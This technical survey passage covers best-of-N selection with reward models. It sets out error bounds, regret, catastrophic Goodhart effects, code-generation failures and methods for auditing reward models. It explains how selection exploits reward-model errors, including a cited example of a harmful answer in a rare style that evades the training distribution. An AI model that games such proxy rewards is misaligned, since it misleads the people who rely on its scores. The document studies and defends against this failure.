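When each answer is either right or wrong, ε_RM² is the Brier score, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines as the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Suppose 1% of the responses to a prompt are correct. A scorer that gives every response a 0 is right for 99% of them and has an ε_RM of 0.1, but it is useless for selection because it can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Reducing ε_RM to 0.01 means cutting the squared error a hundredfold, so the scores would have to explain about 99% of the variance in correctness, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.995.

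Published reward models have fallen far short of this accuracy. In the best-of-32 tests in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, the highest correlation between score and correctness was 0.473. On the prompt with 1% correct responses, that correlation would leave an ε_RM of about 0.088 even after the best linear rescaling, so the squared error would be 77 times too large. The tests use a benchmark from 2024, and newer reward models may well do better.

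The pairwise requirement, at most one misordered pair in 1,000, is similarly strict. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* also derives a limit that doesn't involve coverage. If a scorer orders a share A of the pairs among K candidates correctly, the worst possible regret against the best candidate is

(1 − A)·K(K − 1)/2

capped at 1. With 16 candidates, a regret of 0.1 requires an A of 99.92%. The reason is that one misordered pair out of 120 can lose everything, if the best response has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the error puts one of them on top.

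A reward model can be well calibrated and still be useless for best-of-N selection. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. *Know What You Don't Know* points out that a model that always predicts the average success rate gets a perfect score on this measure. Best-of-N could not use such a model to choose between responses, because it rates them all the same. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that among reward models tested on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate, though the relationship is imperfect.

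### Why best-of-N works with less accurate models

Worst-case bounds don't explain why best-of-N works well in practice. They cover the most harmful arrangement of errors for a given average error, which real reward models presumably don't have on most prompts.

Random errors cause much less regret. An error of typical size σ mostly reorders responses whose true rewards differ by about σ. If true rewards are spread out, the chance of such a near-tie at the top is also roughly proportional to σ, so the expected regret is roughly proportional to σ². *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* proves a bound of this order for independent, normally distributed errors, and tests it by adding simulated errors to nine published tables of outcomes, most of them from robotics. Halving σ divided the actual regret by 3.2 on average, but the worst-case limit based on the correlation by only 1.75. At σ = 0.01, the limit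 was 180 times the actual regret.

A weak correlation between estimated and true reward is less damaging when rewards and errors are normally distributed, as in the model Yu and colleagues analysed. In that model, the fraction of the gain from perfect selection that best-of-N achieves equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.473 would still deliver 47% of the possible gain. In the worst case, with 32 candidates, a correlation below about 0.95 does not guarantee any gain. The 47% figure depends on errors being independent of quality, and a reward model with a consistent weakness, such as overrating confident wrong answers, could do much worse.

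Binary rewards are another possible explanation for why inaccurate reward models are useful, but they aren't enough on their own. They make C* and C_∞ equal, which raises the maximum ε_RM for best-of-N from 0.003 to 0.01. A higher success rate raises it further. If half of all responses are correct, coverage is 2 and an ε_RM of 0.07 is low enough. But correctness also varies more at that success rate, so the scores must still explain 98% of that variance.

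Reward-model errors can also cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the true reward as the sum of a part that depends on the response and a part that depends only on the prompt. Only the first part affects which response is selected. If a reward model's estimates are off by 0.2 for the difficulty of each prompt but by only 0.02 for the differences between responses, its ε_RM over many prompts is about 0.2, while the error that affects selection is 0.02.

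Finally, many of a reward model's errors involve responses that best-of-N would almost never select. Suppose a reward model ranks the top 20% of responses perfectly and orders the other 80% at random. It misorders 32% of all pairs. But best-of-16 almost always samples at least one response from the top 20%, so its win rate is about 93%, compared with 94% for a perfect reward model.

### The errors that cost most

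Reward models with the same mean squared error can cause large regret or none. In the table's example, the best response to a prompt has probability 0.01 and a true reward of 0.90. A common response has a true reward of 0.81, and the rest have at most 0.81. Each row describes a reward model with an ε_RM of 0.01, the figure required above.

| Error | Regret at N = 500 | Regret at N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
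| Scores a worthless response 1.0 (probability 0.0001) | 0.044 | 0.354 |
| Scores a response worth 0.70 just above 0.90 (probability 0.0025) | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| Scores the best response 0.1 too low | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Scores the best response 0.1 too high | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Scores every response 0.01 too high | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The two kinds of error that cause high regret are overrating a rare bad response and underrating the best response so much that another scores higher. The regret from overrating depends on N. At N = 500, a moderately overrated response that usually appears among the samples causes more regret than a completely worthless one that seldom appears. At N = 5,000, the worthless response causes more.

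The regret from underrating the best response depends on how close the other responses are to it in reward. If the rival response had a true reward of 0.79 instead of 0.81, the best response would still be selected with its score of 0.80, and the same error would cause no regret.

The errors in the last two rows are harmless, as is stretching the scale. Shuffling near-ties is almost harmless for expected reward.

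### Low training error with high regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) study this problem for reinforcement learning, where training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. They call it error–regret mismatch, which occurs when a reward model has a low average error on its training distribution but the policy it scores highest has high regret.

They call a training distribution safe if regret stays below a chosen limit L for every reward model whose average absolute error is at most ε. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

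Fluri and colleagues prove that every distribution that gives some probability to every possible response is safe if ε is small enough. However, the permitted ε is proportional to L and to the probability of the rarest response, and they show that this condition is tight up to a factor of √2. The rarest response matters because, for a single prompt, a regret of L requires the errors on two responses to differ by at least L, and such errors hardly affect the average if both responses are very rare. With L = 0.1 and a rarest response that appears once in a million samples, the average error would have to be below about one ten-millionth. Real prompts have far rarer responses, so the error would have to be even smaller.

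A related theorem covers policies that a penalty keeps close to a reference policy. If the reference policy isn't already optimal under the penalised true reward, a small enough reward-model error guarantees an improvement on it. Again, the error may have to be impractically small.

The negative theorems fix the reward model's allowed average error, ε, in advance. A training distribution is unsafe if a bad policy uses only responses that together make up less than a fraction ε of it, because a reward model can give all those responses top scores and still have an average error of at most ε. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no responses with one another, they cannot all be well represented in the training data, so no distribution is safe.

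Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some styles will be nearly absent from any training set, and the reward model could give a high score to a harmful answer in one of them with almost no effect on its training error. They prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, where the training distribution is unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that is sufficiently rare under the reference policy.

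Unlike these policies, best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, which protects it when N is modest. If a harmful style has a total probability of one in a million, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. Likewise, if the average absolute error is 0.001, the average error on the chosen response is at most 0.016 at N = 16. Low training error therefore guarantees that the returned responses are, on average, nearly as good as their scores. It doesn't guarantee that the reward model recognises a rare excellent response, and the protection weakens as N grows.

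The theorems also don't show how often such failures occur. One harmful reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce it. Fluri and colleagues therefore describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't mature enough for high-stakes use.

### How many prompts and responses to label

Lee and colleagues analyse how the error depends on the number of labelled prompts, N_x, and the number of responses labelled for each, N_a. They compare fitting the rewards directly with fitting the differences between rewards for the same prompt. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, the error bound for fitting differences is, up to constants and a logarithm,

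F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R_max)/(N_x·N_a)

where F is the largest absolute value of any candidate function and σ² is the variance of the label noise. More responses per prompt shrink only the second part.

Suppose there are a million candidate functions, F and R_max equal 1, and σ² = 0.25. With the theorem's constants, guaranteeing a squared error of at most 0.0001 with 99% confidence takes about 5.0 million prompts with four labelled responses each. Labelling 16 responses per prompt reduces this only to about 3.9 million prompts. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that once each prompt has a few labelled responses, extra labels are more useful on new prompts.

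Fitting reward differences removes errors caused by the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. But for linear reward functions, Lee and colleagues find that it can increase the variance of the estimates, so fitting the rewards directly can work better when prompt-level errors are small. Results from earlier experiments they review are also mixed.

### Training on the right model's responses

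The bounds use the reward model's average error over the reference model's responses. If another model wrote the training responses, and the reference model is up to B times as likely to write some of them, the squared error can be B times as large as in training. A developer who replaces the reference model should therefore collect new labels for the replacement's responses.

Experiments on process reward models show a related effect. These models score a partial solution by the probability that a language model will complete it correctly, so the right score depends on which model does the completing. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

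r̂ − q₂ = (r̂ − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success probability for the model that generated the training labels and q₂ is the success probability for the model that will finish the solutions. If the labelling model is stronger, q₁ − q₂ is usually positive and the scores are too high.

One study trained a process reward model with 8 billion parameters on visual mathematics problems. When the same model generated both the labels and the test continuations, the reward model's errors centred on zero for a familiar dataset but were much larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters completed each partial solution 16 times, the reward model's scores were too high on average, and more so on the unfamiliar one of two datasets.

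Overestimating every partial solution by the same amount would not change which one is selected. But the overestimate probably varies, because a strong model can recover from a weak start when a smaller one cannot. Generating the continuations with the model that will finish the solutions avoids the problem. Qiao and colleagues instead combine several reward models and give more weight to those with lower scores. They report that this improves both accuracy and selection.

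### Labelling the top-scoring responses

Random samples rarely contain the responses that cause overoptimisation. In the example above, the worthless response makes up one in 10,000 random samples but about one in 20 of the responses that best-of-500 returns, so labelling a few dozen of the returned responses would probably reveal it.

Training on best-of-N winners as well as random samples gives a tighter bound on the reward model's error. Suppose half the training responses are random samples, half are best-of-500 winners, and the mean squared error on the mixture is 0.0001. The mean squared error on the winners is then at most twice that, so the average absolute error on the chosen response is at most 0.014. If all the training responses were random samples and the mean squared error were the same, the bound would be 0.22.

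This limit holds only for the winners in the training distribution. A retrained reward model will choose different winners, whose scores may have new errors, so the developer should repeat the process until new winners look no worse than their scores imply. Keeping the random half also matters, because a reward model trained only on winners may become less accurate on ordinary responses.

### Including correct but unusual answers

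Labelling winners doesn't help when the reward model underrates the best response, because that response doesn't win. Labelling random responses is also inefficient. If the best response has probability 0.01, eight random responses include it only 8% of the time, and it takes about 300 to include it 95% of the time.

On tasks with an answer key or a test suite, the developer can easily sample many responses, keep the correct ones that the reward model scores poorly, and add them to its training data. On other tasks, people or a stronger model may have to write good answers in styles that the reference model seldom uses.

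Outside answers create their own risk. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an image-captioning experiment that trained two reward models, built on a network with 2 billion parameters, on pairs that included the language model's own captions as the worse response. One reward model learned to recognise whether a human or a model had written a caption, and to prefer the human's. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, this preference favoured the worse one.

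Adding only good outside answers could teach a reward model the same shortcut, so the training data should also include bad answers from the same source and in the same unusual styles. The reward model then has to score answers on their content.

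## Testing a reward model on the responses that selection favours

Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest score, so a useful test of the reward model must focus on high-scoring responses. A short formula shows how much each part of the score ranking matters at a given N. It also shows when extra samples lower the true reward, and is the basis for an audit that estimates each part of the regret from labelled responses.

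### The quantile identity

For a given prompt, let a response's score quantile u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no two responses have the same score, the quantile of a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A sample at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u. Then

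J(best-of-N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Khalaf and colleagues use the same weights to tune their selection rules. The identity is exact, and it depends on the scores only through their order.

The weights move towards the top very quickly as N grows:

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
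| 16 | 0.815 | 0.149 | 0.016 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.474 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.632 |

At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Suppose the responses in that 1% have a true reward of 0 instead of an average of 0.8. The average true reward over all responses falls by 0.008, but the average for best-of-64 falls by 0.38. An accuracy measure that weights every response equally can easily miss this fault.

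The same weights give the average error on the chosen response, which is one term of the three-term split. If s(u) is the score at quantile u, this average is ∫ (s(u) − Q(u))·N·u^(N−1) du.

### When another sample lowers the true reward

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what one more sample contributes. It changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, and the winner then jumps over some range of quantiles. It jumps over a particular level u if the first N samples are all below u and the new one is above it, which has probability u^N·(1 − u). The change in expected true reward is therefore

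J(best-of-(N+1)) − J(best-of-N) = ∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u)

In the running example, tied responses share a range of quantiles. Q is 0.4 for C (quantiles up to 0.55), 0.7 for B (0.55 to 0.90), 1.0 for A (0.90 to 0.95) and 0.2 for D (above 0.95). A fifth sample gains 0.012 from the rise in Q at 0.55 and 0.020 from the rise at 0.90, but loses 0.033 from the fall at 0.95. The loss is very slightly larger than the combined gains, so N = 4 is the best choice.

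The formula shows that true reward can fall with N only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of true reward against N has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, so does the curve, and a developer can stop at the first N where another sample doesn't increase true reward. The earlier example in which true reward rose, fell and rose again needed a Q with several turning points.

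Where Q falls determines which values of N are at risk of a decline in true reward. The weight u^N·(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a 65th sample depends mostly on how Q changes near the 98.5th percentile. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top δ of responses, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N's true reward differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this bound is 0.016 at N = 16 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. A test with a few hundred responses per prompt therefore cannot rule out a decline at much larger N.

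### How extreme errors affect the result

Whether Q falls at the top depends on what usually produces a very high score. Gui and colleagues first assume that the score is the true reward plus an error that doesn't depend on the true reward.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A correct response then scores 5 if the reward model's error is 4, and a wrong one scores 5 if the error is 5. The table shows how many times more likely a given score is for a correct response than for a wrong one.

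| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 20 | True reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian), standard deviation 1 | 90 | 290 million | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.2 | 1.2 | Eventually returns to the average |

With normal errors, an error of 20 is so much rarer than an error of 19 that a very high score is almost proof of a correct response. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, so beyond a certain point a higher score is no stronger evidence that the response is correct. If 30% of all responses are correct, the accuracy of best-of-N with these Laplace errors levels off at 54% as N grows.

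In a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, extreme values are much more common than in a light-tailed one. Errors of 19 and 20 are then almost equally likely, so an extreme score is weak evidence of whether the response is correct. As N grows, best-of-N ends up no better than a random sample. If some moderate N does better than a random sample, then some finite N must be best.

These results change if errors are larger on bad responses. Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 for correct responses and 2 for wrong ones. A score of 1 is about twice as likely for a correct response, but a score of 5 is about 65 times as likely for a wrong one. With enough samples, best-of-N almost always returns a wrong response, which is worse than choosing at random. This danger seems realistic, since a reward model may well be less reliable on strange, bad responses than on ordinary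 good ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved related results for selection by a threshold in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider a random response whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail than it does, the average true reward of such responses approaches the average over all responses. If the errors are light-tailed enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of such responses grows without limit.

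Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while its true reward barely changes.

In "Catastrophic Goodhart", Kwa et al. (2024) tested whether real scores look heavy-tailed by scoring 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, which they take as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though a second test with random strings of tokens was less clear. They doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have any errors, so selecting for ever higher scores gains no true reward in the limit.

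The shape of the score distribution is also a poor guide because it depends on an arbitrary scale. Taking the exponential of every score can turn a light tail into a heavy one without changing which response is selected. Q stays the same, so measuring Q directly is safer.

### Simulations and mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of three distributions of true reward, six correlations between score and true reward, and nine kinds of error. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses.

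In the 54 combinations with true rewards spread evenly over a fixed range, the results matched the theory:

- Normal and Laplace errors never produced a clear decline.
- Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six correlations.
- With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at N = 512, because the predicted decline lies further out.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward.

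Another 12 combinations had normally distributed errors whose size depended on the true reward. When errors were larger on good responses, true reward kept rising up to N = 512. When they were larger on bad responses, true reward fell in four of six cases, once to below the level of random choice. It fell in one of those four cases even though the scores ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. These simulations check the mathematics, but we can't learn from them which kinds of error real reward models make.

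In a more realistic test by Gui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 questions and 1,319 GSM8K questions. Four reward models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters scored every answer, once with the question and once without it. When the reward models saw the question, none of the eight curves had a statistically clear decline.

Accuracy clearly declined only when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the question. It peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256. The top 1% of answers were 3.1 points less accurate than average, whereas with the question they were 5.4 points more accurate. The unusual format of the input without the question probably contributed, because the clear decline disappeared when a fixed placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format.

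### Failures in code generation

The largest test used public data from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. PPE includes 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all with checked answers. The prompts come from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, instruction following and Python programming. Four language models from 2024 generated the responses.

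Gui and colleagues paired each of the five benchmarks with each of 13 reward models, which gives 65 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 minus the accuracy of all 32. The tail excess was negative for six pairs, all on the programming benchmark, MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ordered correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
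|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

For the last four reward models, not selecting at all worked best. The wrong programs among the top scores tended to be longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to have valid syntax, define the requested function and include a description of it. Reward models may be scoring polish as if it were correctness, but this comparison doesn't establish the cause of the high scores.

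The results also depended on which language model wrote the code. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs from Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku. A developer should therefore run the test on responses from the reference model the system will use.

Selection with a reward model can lower accuracy on mathematics as well as code. Schweisthal and colleagues found that, for three language models, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew when they selected responses with the small OASST reward model. Huang and colleagues also found that selecting with OASST lowered accuracy on GSM8K. The PPE result suggests only that the 13 reward models, most of them larger than OASST, had their worst faults in programming.

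### Tail calibration compared with ranking accuracy

Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail excess predicts where limiting N would help. For each of the 65 pairs, they split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best N on that half; otherwise, they kept N = 32. They measured the result on the held-out half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Limiting N clearly raised accuracy on the held-out half in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+.

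Prediction was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the limit helps gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 |
| Ranking accuracy over all responses | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 |

The tail excess did about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In these data, the reward models that did badly on the responses they scored highest were also bad at ranking in general, as the MBPP+ table shows. The simulated case with 82.8% ranking accuracy shows that a reward model can rank well in general and still fail on those responses, but this may be uncommon.

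The poor result for the spread of scores suggests that a developer needs labels. But Gui and colleagues didn't test the rule in Best-of-Tails, which also uses only the scores to adjust how conservatively it selects responses.

Averaging ranking accuracy over tasks can hide the problem. In Frick and colleagues' own pairwise test, Nemotron ordered 61% of pairs correctly on average over the five benchmarks, but only 49% on programming. Ranking accuracy for each task is easy to compute and would have revealed the worst cases here. The tail excess is still useful because it shows which values of N are at risk.

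Limiting N where the tail excess was negative raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the six failing pairs. Soft best-of-N based on score ranks, with a tuned temperature, raised it by the same amount.

### Whether benchmark scores predict best-of-N results

A developer choosing between reward models usually starts with a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, most of which have one correct response and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets a point if it scores the correct response highest. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that reward models have trained on them.

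For 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 score on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The benchmark is therefore a good first filter.

PPE provides best-of-N curves for up to 32 samples alongside the curve for perfect selection, but Frick and colleagues designed it to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues list PPE scores and best-of-16 results for 17 reward models that they trained. The correlations with best-of-16 work out as follows:

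| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without three deliberately bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The three bad models were trained on reversed preferences, and any sensible benchmark would detect them. Without them the correlations are noticeably lower, and these lower correlations are more relevant to a developer choosing among decent reward models. PPE looks better than RewardBench 2 here, but 14 related models are too few to be sure. PPE also shares two benchmarks, MATH and IFEval, with the best-of-16 tests.

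The correlations may not carry over to other systems. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak language model to write the 16 responses, because stronger models answered too many questions correctly for the choice among responses to matter much. They also tested only N = 16, where the top 0.1% of scores has almost no influence.

Benchmark scores seem to predict best-of-N results less well when quality depends on individual taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation between benchmark and best-of-N results was 0.26 for the new benchmark and 0.09 for two older ones. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would make them very imprecise.

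### Estimating each part of the regret

A benchmark can narrow the choice, but measuring how much each error adds to the regret requires labelled responses from the developer's own reference model. The audit uses the same kind of labelled pool that is used to choose N, with m responses to each of a few hundred prompts. It uses half the prompts to choose settings and the other half to check them.

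On a right-or-wrong task, the loss from sampling is the probability that a random subset of N responses contains no correct one, which is one minus the earlier estimate of pass@k at k = N. The loss from choosing is a perfect selector's accuracy minus best-of-N's accuracy, which the developer can calculate with the rank weights given earlier.

Suppose 4 of 32 responses are correct, and the reward model ranks them 2nd, 5th, 13th and 23rd from the top. With N = 8, the perfect selector succeeds 70.5% of the time and best-of-8 succeeds 28.3% of the time. The loss from sampling is 0.295 and the loss from choosing is 0.422. A better reward model could therefore help more than extra samples, even though best-of-8 already succeeds more than twice as often as a random choice.

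The test prompts must include hard ones. Frick and colleagues generally removed prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. This makes sense for comparing reward models, but the remaining prompts understate the loss that sampling causes on hard questions. If none of the m responses to a prompt is correct, we also can't tell from them whether a larger N would help.

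To estimate the error on the chosen response, the developer averages r̂ − r* with the same rank weights as for best-of-N. The developer first needs to put the scores on the scale of the true reward, for example by using half of the prompts to convert scores into probabilities of being correct. The tail excess doesn't need this step because it uses only ranks and true rewards. For a given N, the top 1/N of responses is a sensible group to examine.

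If labels are expensive, most of them should go to the highest-scoring responses. With 256 responses per prompt, the top 16 include the one best-of-64 selects about 99% of the time. A few random responses should also be labelled to estimate the average true reward. This partial labelling can't replace a fully labelled pool for measuring the loss from sampling, because a correct response with a low score may go unlabelled.

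To estimate the error on the best response, ε_opt, a developer needs answers already known to be excellent, such as checked solutions or expert responses.

Another useful measure is the share of the reference model's responses that are worse than the known answer but score higher, because a uniform shift in the scores doesn't change it. If that share is 1%, at least one such response appears among 16 samples 15% of the time and among 64 samples 47% of the time. Some known answers should come from the reference model, so that an unfamiliar style can't explain their scores.

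Finally, the developer chooses N from the measured curve, as described earlier. N should never exceed m, even if the curve is still rising at m. If a stronger model supplies the labels, people should check a sample of the top-scoring responses, because it may make the same mistakes as the reward model.

### Estimating with one label per prompt

Companies often have user feedback only on the one response each user saw. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate best-of-N's true reward from such data. For each prompt, they need one labelled response from the reference model and at least N − 1 unlabelled ones.

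If L of the M unlabelled responses score lower than the labelled one and there are no ties, best-of-N makes the labelled response about

w = N · (L choose N − 1) / (M choose N − 1)

times as likely as the reference model does. This is an unbiased estimate of the weight N·u^(N−1) in the quantile identity. At N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 3.8 and a response at the median has a weight of about 0.06. Schweisthal and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the average true reward:

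- The weighted estimate is the average of w times the true reward. It is unbiased but noisy, because a few high-scoring responses have most of the weight.
- The plug-in estimate uses a separate model to predict the true reward of each best-of-N winner in the pool. It has little noise but repeats any error in the predictions.
- BoN-DR starts with the plug-in estimate and adds w times the difference between the true and predicted reward of the labelled response. It remains unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, and good predictions reduce its noise.

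In a simulation with inaccurate predictions, the plug-in estimate was off by 0.049 at N = 8 and 0.369 at N = 256, while BoN-DR was off by at most 0.003. BoN-DR's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time, while the plug-in estimate's intervals never did. However, BoN-DR's intervals were almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8.

On GSM8K, with three language models and two reward models, BoN-DR was the most accurate of the three estimates. At N = 256, the weighted estimate's intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as BoN-DR's. The plug-in estimate was biased even with a reward model that ranked responses well, because a model can rank responses well without accurately predicting their true reward.

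To choose N, Schweisthal and colleagues calculate a lower confidence limit for the improvement over a single sample at each candidate N. Their rule picks the N with the highest limit, or N = 1 if no limit is positive. With many labelled prompts, a 95% limit keeps the chance of doing worse than a single sample to about 5%. In their test with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated improvement.

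Labelling one response per prompt isn't enough to show how much of the loss comes from sampling and how much comes from choosing. If half of all labelled responses are correct, the model might succeed half the time on every prompt, or always on half the prompts and never on the rest. More samples would help a perfect selector in the first case but not in the second. A developer who wants to measure the two losses separately should label several responses for at least some prompts.

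### Repeating the audit when the language model improves

A developer who updates the reference model has to test the reward model again, and the new results can be misleading if quality has several parts. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study a checker that tests one requirement, such as answer format, when success also depends on another, such as a correct answer.

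Suppose a developer measures how often the format checker scores a successful response above a failed one. Let q be the fraction of failed responses that have the right format. This AUC is then

(1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross

where A_own compares successful responses with those in the wrong format, and A_cross compares them with failures in the right format. A perfect format checker has A_own = 1. It can't distinguish between responses that all have the right format, so its A_cross is 0.5 and its overall AUC is 1 − q/2.

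As the language model learns the format, almost all remaining failures have other causes and q approaches 1. On GSM8K, the AUC of a perfect format checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519 after training. Cieślak and Łubiński also show that this test can favour a worse format checker if its scores happen to reflect whether the answer is correct.

Retraining the checker on the improved model's outputs can make it worse. One test used a benchmark for designing programs that analyse heart signals, where the checker had to reject designs that exceeded limits on time and memory. The original checker was almost perfect. After it was retrained on those outputs with labels for overall success, its AUC for detecting violations of the limits fell by 0.09 to 0.12 when the checker was a neural network and by 0.43 to 0.48 when it was a decision-tree model. When the retrained checkers screened candidates for best-of-16,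 the share of selected designs that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

Correct labels for the limits did not always prevent the damage either, because the improved model's outputs contained few violations to learn from. In one of four settings, the AUC still fell by 0.235. Adding an equal number of the old model's outputs prevented the damage in all four settings. These were small classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for large reward models.

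The same problem could affect a developer who retrains a reward model on best-of-N winners, since selection also removes the failures that the reward model already recognises. The developer can guard against this by labelling each requirement separately and keeping a fixed set of old failures for both testing and retraining. New failures become harder to find as the language model improves. If 97% of failed responses have the right format, collecting 50 format failures takes about 1,700 failed responses.
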